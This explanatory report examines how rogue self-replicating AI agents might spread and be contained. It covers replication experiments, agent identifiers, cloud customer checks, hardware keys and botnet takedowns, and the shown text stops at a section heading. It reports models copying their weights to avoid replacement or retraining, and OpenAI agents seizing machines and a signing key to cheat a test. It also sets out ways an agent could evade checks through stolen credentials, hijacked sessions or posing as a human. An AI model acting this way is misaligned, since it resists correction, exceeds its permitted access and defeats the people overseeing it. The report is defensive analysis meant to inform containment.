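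Palisade's targets had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests, and no software to detect an intruder. Each also stored login details for the whole machine in a place that an agent could read once it got into the application. Real applications rarely do this, so a real intruder would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the machine.

Air and colleagues point out that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the security firm Mandiant reports that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The comparison is worrying but somewhat unfair. Many of the intruders in Mandiant's data were presumably trying to stay hidden, and an agent that installs its own model would be more conspicuous at most companies.

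Each run in Palisade's main experiment ended once the new copy had answered. Air and colleagues did not test whether the copy would survive a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. Persistence was one of the models' weak points in RepliBench, and the Palisade results don't show how much it has improved.

Bailey expects even misbehaving agents to struggle against well-protected devices, and he advises installing patches, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. Television boxes attract attackers because their makers and owners so often do none of this.

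### Whether a model would copy itself unprompted

In all three experiments, people told the agents to spread or install a model, so the results are little evidence of whether agents would try this without being told to. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, but Air and colleagues cite three other experiments in which models attempted it under particular conditions.

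In one experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that a different model would replace them. In a third, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a comparison group.

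In each experiment, the researchers gave the model both a motive and an opportunity to copy itself, so the percentages don't predict how often a model would do so in ordinary use. They do suggest that a model's inclination to copy itself depends heavily on the circumstances, so a test that finds no attempts is evidence only about the circumstances tested.

Refusals are also a poor guide to a model's inclinations. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the requests at the first step of Palisade's chain, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third, although the task was essentially the same. Air and colleagues suspect that the name of one target in the prompt caused many of the refusals at the third step. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that practically every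 method available online for removing safeguards works.

The usual argument for expecting future models to be inclined to copy themselves is that an agent with a long task is more likely to finish it if it keeps running and has more computers. Training that rewards finishing long tasks may therefore also reward agents for copying themselves and acquiring resources, even if they don't value their own survival. OpenAI's agents fit part of this pattern in July, when they took over outside machines because it helped them cheat on a test. They had no use for copying their weights, because OpenAI was running the model for them.

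A model with no inclination to copy itself may still do so if a person tells it to. In Palisade's chain of four servers, each copy passed the original instruction on to the next, so nobody had to give it again. If such an agent were released on real machines, its copies would still have the instruction after the person who released it wanted to stop it or went to prison. The lack of spontaneous attempts in AISI's tests is reassuring about models escaping on their own, but it isn't evidence about models that were told to copy themselves.

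### Carrying the weights or borrowing a model

Zhou and Freeman describe "weight-based replicators", which bring their model with them to each new machine or download it again there. An agent can also spread without any weights by using outside models for inference, for example through stolen keys. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* discusses agents of this type, which copy their "personality", a few text files containing their instructions and memories.

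Copying a few text files takes seconds, and almost any computer can run the program that sends them to a model. An agent of this type could therefore spread far faster than the models in the three experiments, and it could use a stronger model than would fit on the machines it takes over. It would need continued access to that model, a problem the criminals in Amazon's investigation had already solved by pooling stolen keys.

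Such an agent is vulnerable because every copy depends on an outside provider for inference. If all the copies used one provider, that provider could stop a million of them as quickly as one. An agent that copies its own weights doesn't need a provider, but it does need powerful hardware or a large amount of weaker hardware, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes even on Palisade's GPU servers.

An agent may well combine the two, as the Toronto worm did inside a single network, or start with stolen keys and install local weights where it finds a GPU. Cancelling the keys would then stop the many fast copies but leave a few slower ones running. Those could replace the lost copies only if they found new keys, and a copy with its own model could keep looking for as long as its machine stayed on.

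### What is left to revoke

Cancelling a stolen key works because the provider checks the key whenever an agent calls the model. With local weights, the model runs on the seized machine and nobody checks an account, so there is nothing to cancel. The company that published the weights receives no request and probably doesn't know that this copy exists. It can stop new downloads from its website, but existing copies will keep working. Hugging Face could refuse downloads to suspicious machines, but the agent could then copy the weights from a machine that already had them, as it did in most of Palisade's successful runs.

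Replacing the login details the agent stole is still worthwhile because it stops the agent from coming back the same way, but it does not stop a copy that is already running.

The common-cause argument holds so far, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the account with the AI company is the only one that matters. Palisade rented the four servers in its chain from three cloud companies, each of which had a customer on record and could have switched off that customer's machine. If the servers had belonged to real victims, the companies could have done this without knowing anything about the agent, but they would have needed a reason to look, and soon, because a new copy appeared every 54 minutes. Capable GPUs are expensive and many of their users rent them, so many of the best machines for a weight-based replicator belong to a company that can turn them off.

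The owner of a television box has an account with an internet provider, even though no hosting company is involved. According to Engadget, Anthropic suggests that providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit their connections to a short list of safe websites. Engadget reports that this worked very well against Mirai. A provider that sees suspicious traffic on a line can look up who pays for the line and call them, without identifying the agent or its developer. The customer on record is the victim, as expected from the common-cause argument, and is also the person the provider needs to reach.

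## Customer checks at cloud providers and registries of AI agents

Customer checks and agent registries would record who is responsible for a rented server or an AI agent, much as an internet provider's billing records show who pays for a line. The US government has proposed a detailed customer check, and researchers have described what an agent's identifier could look like. Neither scheme is in general use, but both are specific enough for us to assess what they would reveal about a rogue agent.

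### The US proposal for cloud customers

The US Department of Commerce's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. The department complained that foreign hackers rent American servers and quickly move to new ones after an attack. Some foreign resellers of American computing may not record their customers' identities, so investigators can't find out from them who rented a server.

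The rule would apply to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The definition includes free trials, proxy services and whole rented machines. The rule would also cover US resellers, but not foreign subsidiaries of US companies. The department estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing.

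A company would have to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. But it would have to verify the identities of foreign customers only. If the customer is an organisation, the same requirements would apply to anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. Companies could choose how to verify identities, with or without documents, provided they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

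The Department of Commerce defines a customer as whoever contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account. The provider checks customers when they open an account, and checks any new owner who joins later. A thief who logs in with a stolen key isn't checked, because they neither open an account nor join as an owner. The department asked whether companies should request the details again when a foreign person uses an account inactive for more than two years, but most thieves would prefer an account in regular use, where their activity is less obvious.

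The rule would also make companies report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. This reporting requirement would not affect a rogue agent that runs a finished model, because running a model is inference, not training.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. A database of AI policy documents still listed it as proposed in May 2026, and it does not appear to have taken effect since. Without the rule, each cloud company decides what to ask its customers. Commenters told the department that companies normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and had no common standard beyond that.

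### What an agent's identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. Two people who use the same model have separate instances, so an attacker may hijack one while the other behaves normally. The identifier would come with information that other parties might need, such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that the instance created or that created it. If an agent divided a telephone scam among 20 helpers, an investigator who caught one could use the linked identifiers to find the others.

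The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, would issue the identifier and send it with each request to an outside service. The service would have to check that nobody had altered the identifier on the way, that the deployer had issued it, and that it belonged to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature proves who issued the identifier. To stop one agent from using another's identifier, the deployer would also have to bind each identifier to its agent's output. Chan and colleagues suggest doing this by adapting an existing standard for recording where digital content came from.

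This binding works best if the deployer handles the agent's requests. Many agents run their commands through a program on someone else's machine, and whoever controls that program can remove the identifier before sending a request.

Agents that people run themselves have no deployer. Chan and colleagues leave the details for later work but suggest issuing identifiers to these agents through an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites certificates for encrypted connections. A basic website certificate shows that someone controls a web address. If agents could get identifiers as easily, the services they visit could recognize a returning agent but would not know who was responsible for it.

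In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat linking an agent to a responsible party as a separate step, which they call identity binding. Someone first authenticates a person or company, then connects that identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it when the law required. The paper leaves open whether there should be a registry of agent identifiers at all.

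The US standards agency, NIST, is working on a narrower version. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) considers how a company could identify its own agents, control what they may do and connect their actions to the people who authorised them. It also considers what information an agent's identity should include and whether it should last for one task or longer. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it wouldn't yet help a website decide whether to admit a stranger's agent.

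*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. By November 2026, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and was inviting more. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale, and nothing NIST has released so far settles the question.

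### How a cancelled identifier reaches the services

Cancelling an agent's identifier has no effect until the cancellation reaches the services that accept it. A service could check the identifier with the issuer at every request. The cancellation would then take effect immediately, but the service would stop working for every agent if it couldn't reach the issuer. The issuer could instead hand out credentials that expire after, say, an hour, and refuse to renew them once the identifier is cancelled. The agent would then keep its access for up to an hour. Booth and colleagues also mention SCIM, a standard that lets one system create, change and remove accounts in others, as a possible way to revoke agents' identities.

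A shared identifier would be easier to cancel than the separate keys that services issue today. If an agent had keys for 30 services, somebody would have to cancel all 30. With a shared identifier, the first service to notice a problem could report it to the deployer, who could shut down the agent or cancel the identifier everywhere.

However, Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with limits on how many requests they could make. An agent that had lost its identifier could then continue without one. If a service limited such agents to one action a minute, the intruder on AWS's decoy would have needed just over an hour and a half for the 94 actions it performed in 12.7 minutes. The limit would give a defender more time but would not keep the intruder out.

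### One agent in three places

Suppose both schemes are in force, and a small furniture company in Portugal sets up an agent to manage its online shop. The agent is built on an open-weight model, and the company has registered the agent in its own name. The agent later stops following the company's instructions and starts looking for other computers to run on.

| Where the agent runs | What the customer check shows | What the registry shows |
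|---|---|---|
| A US server rented in the furniture company's name | The furniture company, which is responsible for the agent | The agent and the furniture company |
| The stolen cloud account of a Canadian architect | The architect, who is a victim | Nothing, or the architect's own agent |
| A hijacked computer in an insurance office | Nothing, because nobody rents a server | Nothing, or the insurer's own agent |

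The agent can rent the first server openly because the company authorised it to rent extra servers at busy times. The cloud provider verifies the company and its owners, accepts its card and starts the server. The provider has correctly identified the customer but has no way of knowing that the agent no longer obeys that customer. The check does not stop the agent, but it lets anyone who later complains about the server reach the company in one step. The company can then shut the server down and cancel the agent's identifier.

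If the company has found out and frozen its card, the agent can no longer rent openly. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't be a customer in its own right, so it would have to pose as a human or a company. Posing as an American would work best, because the provider would have to collect an American's details but not verify them. The Department of Commerce asked whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

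In the second case, the architect passed her provider's check two years ago. The agent finds a key that she left in public code and uses it to start a GPU server. Since she already has an account, the provider has no new customer to verify. It records the internet address from which the agent connects, but the rest of its information is about the architect.

The architect may also have a registered agent whose credential is stored in the same account. If the credential is an ordinary string, the rogue agent can present it and the registry will confirm that it is valid. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agents' identities, points out that such keys do not prove identity, because anyone who has one can use it. A credential bound to the output of the architect's agent would be harder to misuse if services checked the binding.

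In the third case, the agent takes over a receptionist's computer at an insurance company. The receptionist is already signed in to her email and the company's customer database, so the agent's activity there looks like that of a verified employee. Nobody consults the registry, because the agent presents itself as her. NIST warns that even agents a company installs on purpose can impersonate employees when they run under the employees' accounts, and an intruder's agent can do the same.

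A receptionist's computer is probably too weak to run the model, so the agent may still depend on a server elsewhere. If that server is the one the agent rented openly, the furniture company can switch it off. If it is in the architect's account, she or her provider can switch it off once they notice it.

### Whether customer checks push agents from buying to stealing

Some commenters told the Department of Commerce that its rule would be ineffective because skilled attackers would avoid identity checks. Such attackers probably would, but the checks could still be worthwhile if avoiding them left attackers worse off, and stolen servers are in some ways worse for attackers than rented ones.

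A rented server can run for as long as someone pays for it and nobody complains, but the owner of a stolen account may notice the theft at any moment. Suppose a server rented under a false name lasts 60 days and a stolen account lasts three. To keep ten servers running, an agent would have to rent a new one every six days or steal more than three accounts a day. Relying on theft would require 20 times as many replacements, and each theft could fail or alert somebody.

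Stolen accounts can provide powerful hardware. The intruder in Sysdig's case used one to get a server with eight GPUs. Agents would be limited to much weaker machines only if they ended up on office computers or household devices. The check would therefore make an agent's supply of computing less stable, but not necessarily less powerful.

An agent that failed the check could also get computing power without stealing it. The rule would not apply to foreign cloud companies or the foreign subsidiaries of American ones, so the agent could try those. It could also pay someone to open an account for it or to buy GPUs in a shop. Commenters warned that another part of the proposal, a power to restrict certain foreign customers' accounts, would drive honest business to companies abroad. A check in one country might likewise push many rogue agents to other sellers before it pushed any to steal.

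Customer checks also achieve less against an agent that would not have bought a server anyway. The agents in the campaign that Amazon found were already stealing their inference, so a check on buying would have made little difference to them. Checks would matter most for an agent that had money but was bad at hacking. They were an obstacle for the models that AISI tested in RepliBench, but newer models are better at installing themselves on machines they have broken into, which makes theft a more practical alternative to buying.

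Customer checks can also do harm by pushing agents towards theft. Stealing a server harms someone from the start, while paying for one may harm nobody until the agent misuses it. The case for checks therefore depends on theft being so much harder than buying that most of the agents turned away get no server at all.

An agent that poses convincingly as a human can get past this defence and keep buying. The check also doesn't stop an agent already on the architect's computer, which can start servers through her account without applying for anything.

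### Refusing agents that show no credential

If services refused agents without a valid identifier, a rogue agent could still run its model on a server but could do far less. For example, it might be unable to send an email or pay a bill.

Chan and colleagues expect this to be most practical for services that deal only with agents. For example, a company could offer agents a separate entrance to its website and admit only those with identifiers. To make agents use it, the company could allow more requests there and limit requests through the human entrance to a rate few people would reach.

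A service that also deals with people and ordinary software can't conclude that a visitor without an agent identifier is a rogue agent, because customers with browsers and price-comparison programs don't have one either. Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, but only as a stopgap because they tend to be unreliable. A service could also look for visitors who act faster than people do. An agent could avoid this test by slowing down, but it would then do less damage in a day.

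A stricter rule would require every visitor to prove that they were human or present an agent's identifier. Researchers have designed ways for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. Once the furniture company cancelled its agent's identifier, the agent would be locked out unless it could use a real person's proof. This seems to be the best version of the defence, but it would also lock out a lot of harmless software and require people to prove they are human to websites they now visit freely.

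Chan and colleagues would require identifiers only where agents can do the most harm, such as large payments and services for contacting people. That keeps the burden small, and banks already check their customers more carefully than most websites do.

Even the stricter rule would be hard to enforce against the agent on the receptionist's computer, because she proved that she was human when she signed in that morning and the agent is using her session. Requiring fresh proof before each payment would interrupt the agent, but it would also interrupt the receptionist. If the insurer had a registered agent on the same computer, the rogue agent could use that agent's session instead, and the service would accept the rogue agent as authorised.

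### Keys that cannot leave the machine

An ordinary key works from anywhere, so criminals can pool stolen ones. Manufacturers can prevent this by putting a secret key in a chip that signs messages with it but never releases it. The service accepts a request only if it has a fresh signature, so a thief who copies the machine's files can't sign anything elsewhere.

Some protocols achieve part of this in software. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a service ties an access token to a secret key, and anyone who presents the token must also prove that they have the key. NIST thinks this can prevent many kinds of token theft. But if the key is stored as a file on the machine, an intruder may be able to copy both the token and the key.

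Booth and colleagues ask whether agents' identities should be tied to particular hardware and how anyone would enforce this. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* argues that every agent should have a named human owner, short-lived credentials and an identity that comes from secure hardware. Entrust sells identity systems and does not base its recommendation on a published test against an intruder.

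Such keys would have made it much harder to run the campaign that Amazon found. The operators would have had to keep control of every victim's machine and send their requests through it. The METR thief, who could also log in to the machine, might still have managed this, but three weeks of heavy use would have passed through a machine that METR could inspect.

The protection is much weaker against an agent that is already on the machine that holds the key. The chip signs requests from any software that has permission to use it, so an agent with the receptionist's permissions gets the same signature as she does. The signature also makes the agent's requests look more like hers to a service that trusts her key.

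Some security keys produce a signature only when someone touches them, which an agent can't do by itself. But if one touch in the morning opens a session for the whole day, the agent may be able to use that session without another touch. It could also keep prompting a receptionist to touch the key until she gives in. NIST describes a similar attack, in which attackers send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one.

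Hardware keys still make it easier to remove the agent. Once the insurer has cleaned the receptionist's computer, the agent cannot use her key from anywhere else, and the insurer doesn't have to worry about copies of it. The insurer would still have to look for anything the agent created while it had access, such as a new user.

The issuer of the identifiers needs this protection most. Anyone with its signing key could forge identifiers for agents that were never registered, and every service that trusted the issuer would accept them. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents used a signing key they had found to make themselves administrators. Secure hardware could have stopped them from copying the key, but not from using the machine that held it to sign for them.

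### Watching for a change of user

After verifying a customer, a provider could keep monitoring how the account is used. If the architect normally stores drawings from an office in Toronto and her account suddenly rents a large GPU server from another country, the provider can pause the request and ask her to confirm it. This alerts her to the theft and makes the agent pass a check it had avoided by stealing the account.

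The proposed rule would allow this. It would require companies to tell the Department of Commerce how they detect malicious activity, and would exempt those that could show they followed good security practices to deter abuse. The department suggested that better records of what happened on a company's systems might count towards an exemption. But the rule would not treat a sudden change in how someone uses an account as a reason to verify the customer again.

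When monitoring flags an account, asking the customer to confirm the unusual request is much more practical than suspending the account automatically, because most alarms may be false. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 are currently hijacked, and its monitoring each day flags 90 of those and one in every 1,000 honest accounts. It would get about 1,090 alarms a day, of which only one in 12 would be genuine. Suspending all the flagged accounts would lock out about 1,000 honest customers a day, whereas asking 1,090 customers for confirmation is a small burden for a company of that size.

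The provider has to ask the architect through a channel the agent does not control, because an agent that can read her email can confirm the request itself. The provider could ask for a video call or a photograph of her face next to her passport, though one of the ARTEX campaigns tried to get past checks like these with deepfakes. An agent good enough at posing as her would pass the second check as well.

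If the agent worked from the architect's own computer, it would have her usual network address, her device and perhaps her working hours, so the provider could judge it only by what it did. A request for a large GPU server would still look strange, but an agent that only read her files and sent a few messages might do only things she does herself.

Companies can make this easier by giving their own agents narrow permissions. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity, tightly limited rights and continuous verification. If the insurer's agent may only answer customers' questions, a request to pay an invoice will fail even with a valid credential. CISA and its partners also warn that an attacker could use an agent with excessive rights to approve payments while the company's records showed nothing unusual.

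### Tracing an agent that the checks did not stop

A check that fails to stop an agent may still help trace where it came from. The Department of Commerce designed its rule largely for this purpose. The rule would require companies to keep their records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, so that police could still get them if an attack came to light later.

The records for the server that the agent rented openly identify the furniture company. Those for the stolen account identify the architect, who can confirm the theft and cancel the key. They also show the IP address the agent connected from. If that address belongs to the insurer's office, investigators can ask the insurer to examine its computers. If the agent was using a proxy service, they have to ask the company that runs it.

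Each of these steps takes time, perhaps because investigators need a warrant or because a company is slow to answer. If a step takes a week and the agent moves every day, the investigators will never catch up with it. They can still trace the agent back to where it started, as long as nobody has deleted the records. Keeping records for two years is therefore more useful for finding the agent's origin than its present location.

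Stolen agent identifiers could mislead investigators. If the rogue agent presented the identifier of the architect's agent while sending spam, everyone who complained would name her. Chan and colleagues warn of false accusations against innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show that the problem lay with the identifier. They recommend that investigators not rely on an identifier alone, and that everyone who can see an identifier also be able to see when someone has compromised it.

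With that caution, investigators could learn something even from a stolen identifier. If 12 services complained about the same identifier, its issuer would know that the incidents were probably connected, which none of the services could see alone. Each service could also supply the address its visitor had connected from. An agent could avoid leaving this trail by presenting no identifier, but it would lose whatever access the identifier gave it.

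An agent that acts as the receptionist leaves no identifier, and no cloud provider has a record of it. Investigators would have to rely on the insurer's logs and whatever the agent left on the receptionist's computer. Identifying the right developer can be slow even in a well-documented case, as it was at Hugging Face.

If investigators did trace the agent back to the furniture company, the company might not know where the agent was either. But it could tell them which model the agent ran on and which passwords it had been given, and the account owners could then change those passwords.

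## How botnets have been taken down, and how some came back

Even after a rogue agent has been traced to its origin, it still has to be removed from the machines it has taken over. The best precedents are botnet takedowns. Botnet operators are often unknown or abroad, and the infected machines mostly belong to people who don't know anything is wrong. Police and companies have cut off millions of infected machines at a time, but they have cleaned far fewer, and some of the operators were back at work within two years.

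### Emotet

Emotet spread through spam emails and then installed other malware, such as ransomware, on the computers it infected. It appears to have infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of the botnet's infrastructure that January.

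Police gained lawful access to Emotet's servers in their own countries and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers were programmed to fetch updates from these servers, so they would download the new file at the next update, and police did not have to approach each victim. The file then stopped Emotet's operators from communicating with those computers.

The police file did not remove any ransomware or password-stealing software that Emotet had already installed. The Justice Department does not say how many computers downloaded the file, so 1.6 million is the most that the operation could have cut off, and the figure does not show how many ended up free of malware. The FBI also warned more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised addresses on their networks, and authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of other addresses. Many of the servers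 that distributed Emotet were ordinary websites that the operators had hacked.

The day after the announcement, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021) asked what would stop the gang, which still had its software, from setting up new hardware. Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on machines TrickBot already controlled.

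### The KV botnet

The KV botnet was much smaller. Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, used it to hide the origin of its attacks on critical infrastructure. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes an FBI operation in December 2023 that removed the botnet's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. Most were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates.

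The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers* reports that the US government obtained a court order to disable the hackers' tools remotely. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need a separate order for each district or the owners' permission. The FBI first tested the operation on the same models of router that the botnet had infected. It then deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet.

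The blocks lasted only until someone restarted the router, which many people do when their internet is slow. After that, the router could be reinfected unless its owner had taken other precautions. The FBI urged owners to replace the old routers, since even a cleaned one still had the weaknesses that had let the hackers in.

Within days of the FBI's operation, the network company Lumen saw the hackers trying to break into large numbers of NetGear routers to rebuild the botnet.

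### Kimwolf

Kimwolf is a botnet made up mostly of Android television boxes. Its operators sold access to them for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. On 19 March 2026, American authorities used warrants to seize domains and servers from Kimwolf and three similar botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people alleged to run them. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four botnets at more than three million devices. The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) attributes more than two million of those to Kimwolf and reports that Lumen also blocked traffic to the control servers.

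The Justice Department does not report cleaning any devices. It aimed to disrupt communication between the operators and the devices, so the malware presumably remained installed.

Another measure, fixing residential proxy services, had already weakened Kimwolf without touching the boxes. These services let customers send their internet traffic through other people's home connections. Kimwolf spread through them by using a weakness that let it reach devices on the home network that the router would normally shield from outsiders. The security company Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, and dozens of proxy providers fixed their networks. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) credits those fixes with helping to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. Krebs on Security's earlier *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS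 Attacks* (2026) says more cautiously that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf "somewhat", and that newer botnets had since copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

It is unclear whether Kimwolf survived the March seizure. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version that finds its controller through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of computers. No company keeps the directory entry, so there is no one a court can order to remove it. The developers had also added a backup control channel in response to takedowns in December 2025. But Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research group that analysed this version, found it on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure, so the discovery does not show that it survived. CyberScoop also reports that the original operators may not have built this version.

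The controller itself still runs on ordinary servers. Unit 42 traced 22 related machines to one network in Saint Petersburg, where an American seizure warrant has no force. Network operators elsewhere can still block traffic to those machines. Unit 42 also advises companies to watch for devices that query a blockchain, since a television box has little reason to do so.

### XCPE

In autumn 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. It was the most recent large action against a botnet of household devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concludes with high confidence that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the malware into them. Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, and against the domains of more than a dozen other malware families that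 Videostrong's customers had installed through the boxes. Google estimates that the legal action will also cut off at least ten million other devices, which those customers had infected in other ways.

The boxes are very hard to clean. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage after a restart. A factory reset may not help either, according to PCQuest's *Google disrupts Android TV malware botnet*, which advises owners to disconnect compromised boxes until a reliable fix is available.

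The four operations compare as follows.

| | Emotet | KV | Kimwolf and three others | XCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2021 | December 2023 | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Size | About 1.6 million computers | Hundreds of US routers | More than 3 million devices | More than 1.3 million television boxes |
| Legal authority | Police powers over servers in several countries | US court order | US seizure warrants | Legal action by Google |
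| Main method | Police file in place of an update | Remote removal | Seizure of domains and servers | Takedown of domains and servers |
| Machines cleaned | No count given | Hundreds | None reported | None reported |
| What remained | Other malware, and the gang's software | Routers open to reinfection | Infected devices | Malware built into the boxes |

### Operators who came back

A botnet's operators can return even if they don't recover the machines they lost. In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices run by Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that works for the Chinese government. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* records that the operators tried to stop the FBI and failed. But Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks*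 (2026) reports that another of the company's tools, which broke into networks through targeted phishing emails, was still running in March 2026, 18 months after the takedown. The FBI seized seven more of the company's domains that October.

In July 2026 the FBI and several companies seized hundreds of domains from NetNut, a proxy service with at least two million devices. Google Cloud warned that operators who lose devices this way can buy replacement capacity from competitors, because the same botnets are constantly resold.

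These comebacks relied on people. A rogue agent without human help would be easier to eliminate permanently than Emotet if defenders could reach every copy, but one surviving copy with a working model might be enough to start again.

### Which methods need a central control point

Seizing a server works only if the infected machines depend on it. Computers infected with Emotet took orders and updates from servers, so whoever controlled those servers could cut the computers off. Blocking traffic to known control servers, as Lumen did against Kimwolf, has the same limitation. If the machines can find another controller, defenders have to identify and block that one too.

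Authorities can remove malware remotely without a control server. For each KV router, the FBI needed the router's address, a way to send it commands and legal permission. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports a more recent operation, in which American authorities removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized domains used to spread it. Both operations involved far fewer devices than a botnet of television boxes.

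A botnet without a central server can still have a weakness that all its machines share. The machines in Sality, which began in 2003, passed messages directly to one another and kept lists of other infected machines. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike attacked those lists and tricked the network into permanently cutting off the machines on them (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Police in several countries also seized Sality's domains.

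Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its life. *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of over 15,000, presumably the number still infected near the end. Those machines had lost contact with the operator but still had the malware, so the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to find them and help clean them up.

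Internet providers can also restrict an infected customer's connection, whether or not the botnet has a controller. Fixing the weakness a botnet uses to spread doesn't require a control point either, as the proxy providers showed with Kimwolf.

### If infected machines can reason for themselves

A computer infected with Emotet received no new instructions once it was cut off from its operators. The Toronto worm, however, carried its own model, and Guan and colleagues point out that it had no single point of control that defenders could remove to stop it spreading. Against such a worm, defenders would have to fall back on the methods used against KV, finding each machine that runs the model and cleaning or isolating it.

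An agent without a local model still needs outside inference, so cutting it off from its controller remains useful. The new version of Kimwolf can find a replacement controller without AI, but only by following rules its developers wrote in advance, so researchers who obtained a copy could learn where it would look. An agent might instead search for an exposed model server that neither it nor the defenders knew about beforehand. Defenders could not block that server in advance, but they could watch for the agent's search.

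Local reasoning might also make the Sality method less reliable. Sality's machines all followed the same rules, so one trick worked across the network. AI agents given the same false information could respond in different ways, and some might check it before acting. But agents trying to find one another after losing contact have to accept messages from machines they don't know, and police could send some of those messages. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large group of agents.

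An agent might also respond to a removal while it was happening. The KV malware worked without determining why a router had stopped communicating, but an agent with copies in several places could notice that they were disappearing and try to spread faster or move elsewhere. Police would then have more reason to act on all the machines at once, which is much harder across several countries than on one company's servers.

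### When the owner is abroad, unknown or silent

A court can usually authorise a takedown only within its own country. Realitatea de Sălaj's *FBI și SRI au destructurat o rețea de hackeri ruși* describes Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI removed malicious settings from routers that Russian military intelligence was using to steal passwords. Agencies from 15 other countries took part, and Romania's intelligence service confirmed that the same infrastructure had affected organisations in Romania. But the FBI sent its court-authorised commands only to routers in the United States. Romanian authorities or the owner would have to deal with a similar router in Bucharest.

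The Emotet operation partly avoided this problem because infected computers around the world connected to servers that police already controlled. For an agent with no such server, each country would have to authorise and organise its own removals. If one country took no action, the agent could use machines there to attack cleaned machines elsewhere.

Officials may also not know who owns a machine. In the KV case, the FBI asked internet providers to notify owners whose contact details were not publicly available. That should reach the person who pays for the connection, but they still have to work out which device is infected and what to do about it, which could take some time in a home with several cameras and television boxes. If the device is an XCPE box, following the usual advice to restart it would bring the malware straight back.

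If the owner doesn't respond, the internet provider can restrict the connection, but this may interrupt something important. XCPE's malware also turned up in telehealth devices, so a provider that cut off every infected household could cut some patients off from remote care. The FBI's tests on KV routers reduced the risk of breaking them, but nobody could test in advance every combination of devices that an agent might infect.

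AI also makes it harder to decide what police may delete. The Emotet operation covered only information that the botnet's operators had installed, not the owners' own data. An agent might use a model that the owner had installed for legitimate work, or store its notes among the owner's documents. Deleting the model could interrupt the owner's business, but leaving it might give another copy of the agent something to run on. A court order that was clear enough for router malware could be much less clear about which of these files police may delete.

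### Removing footholds faster than new ones appear

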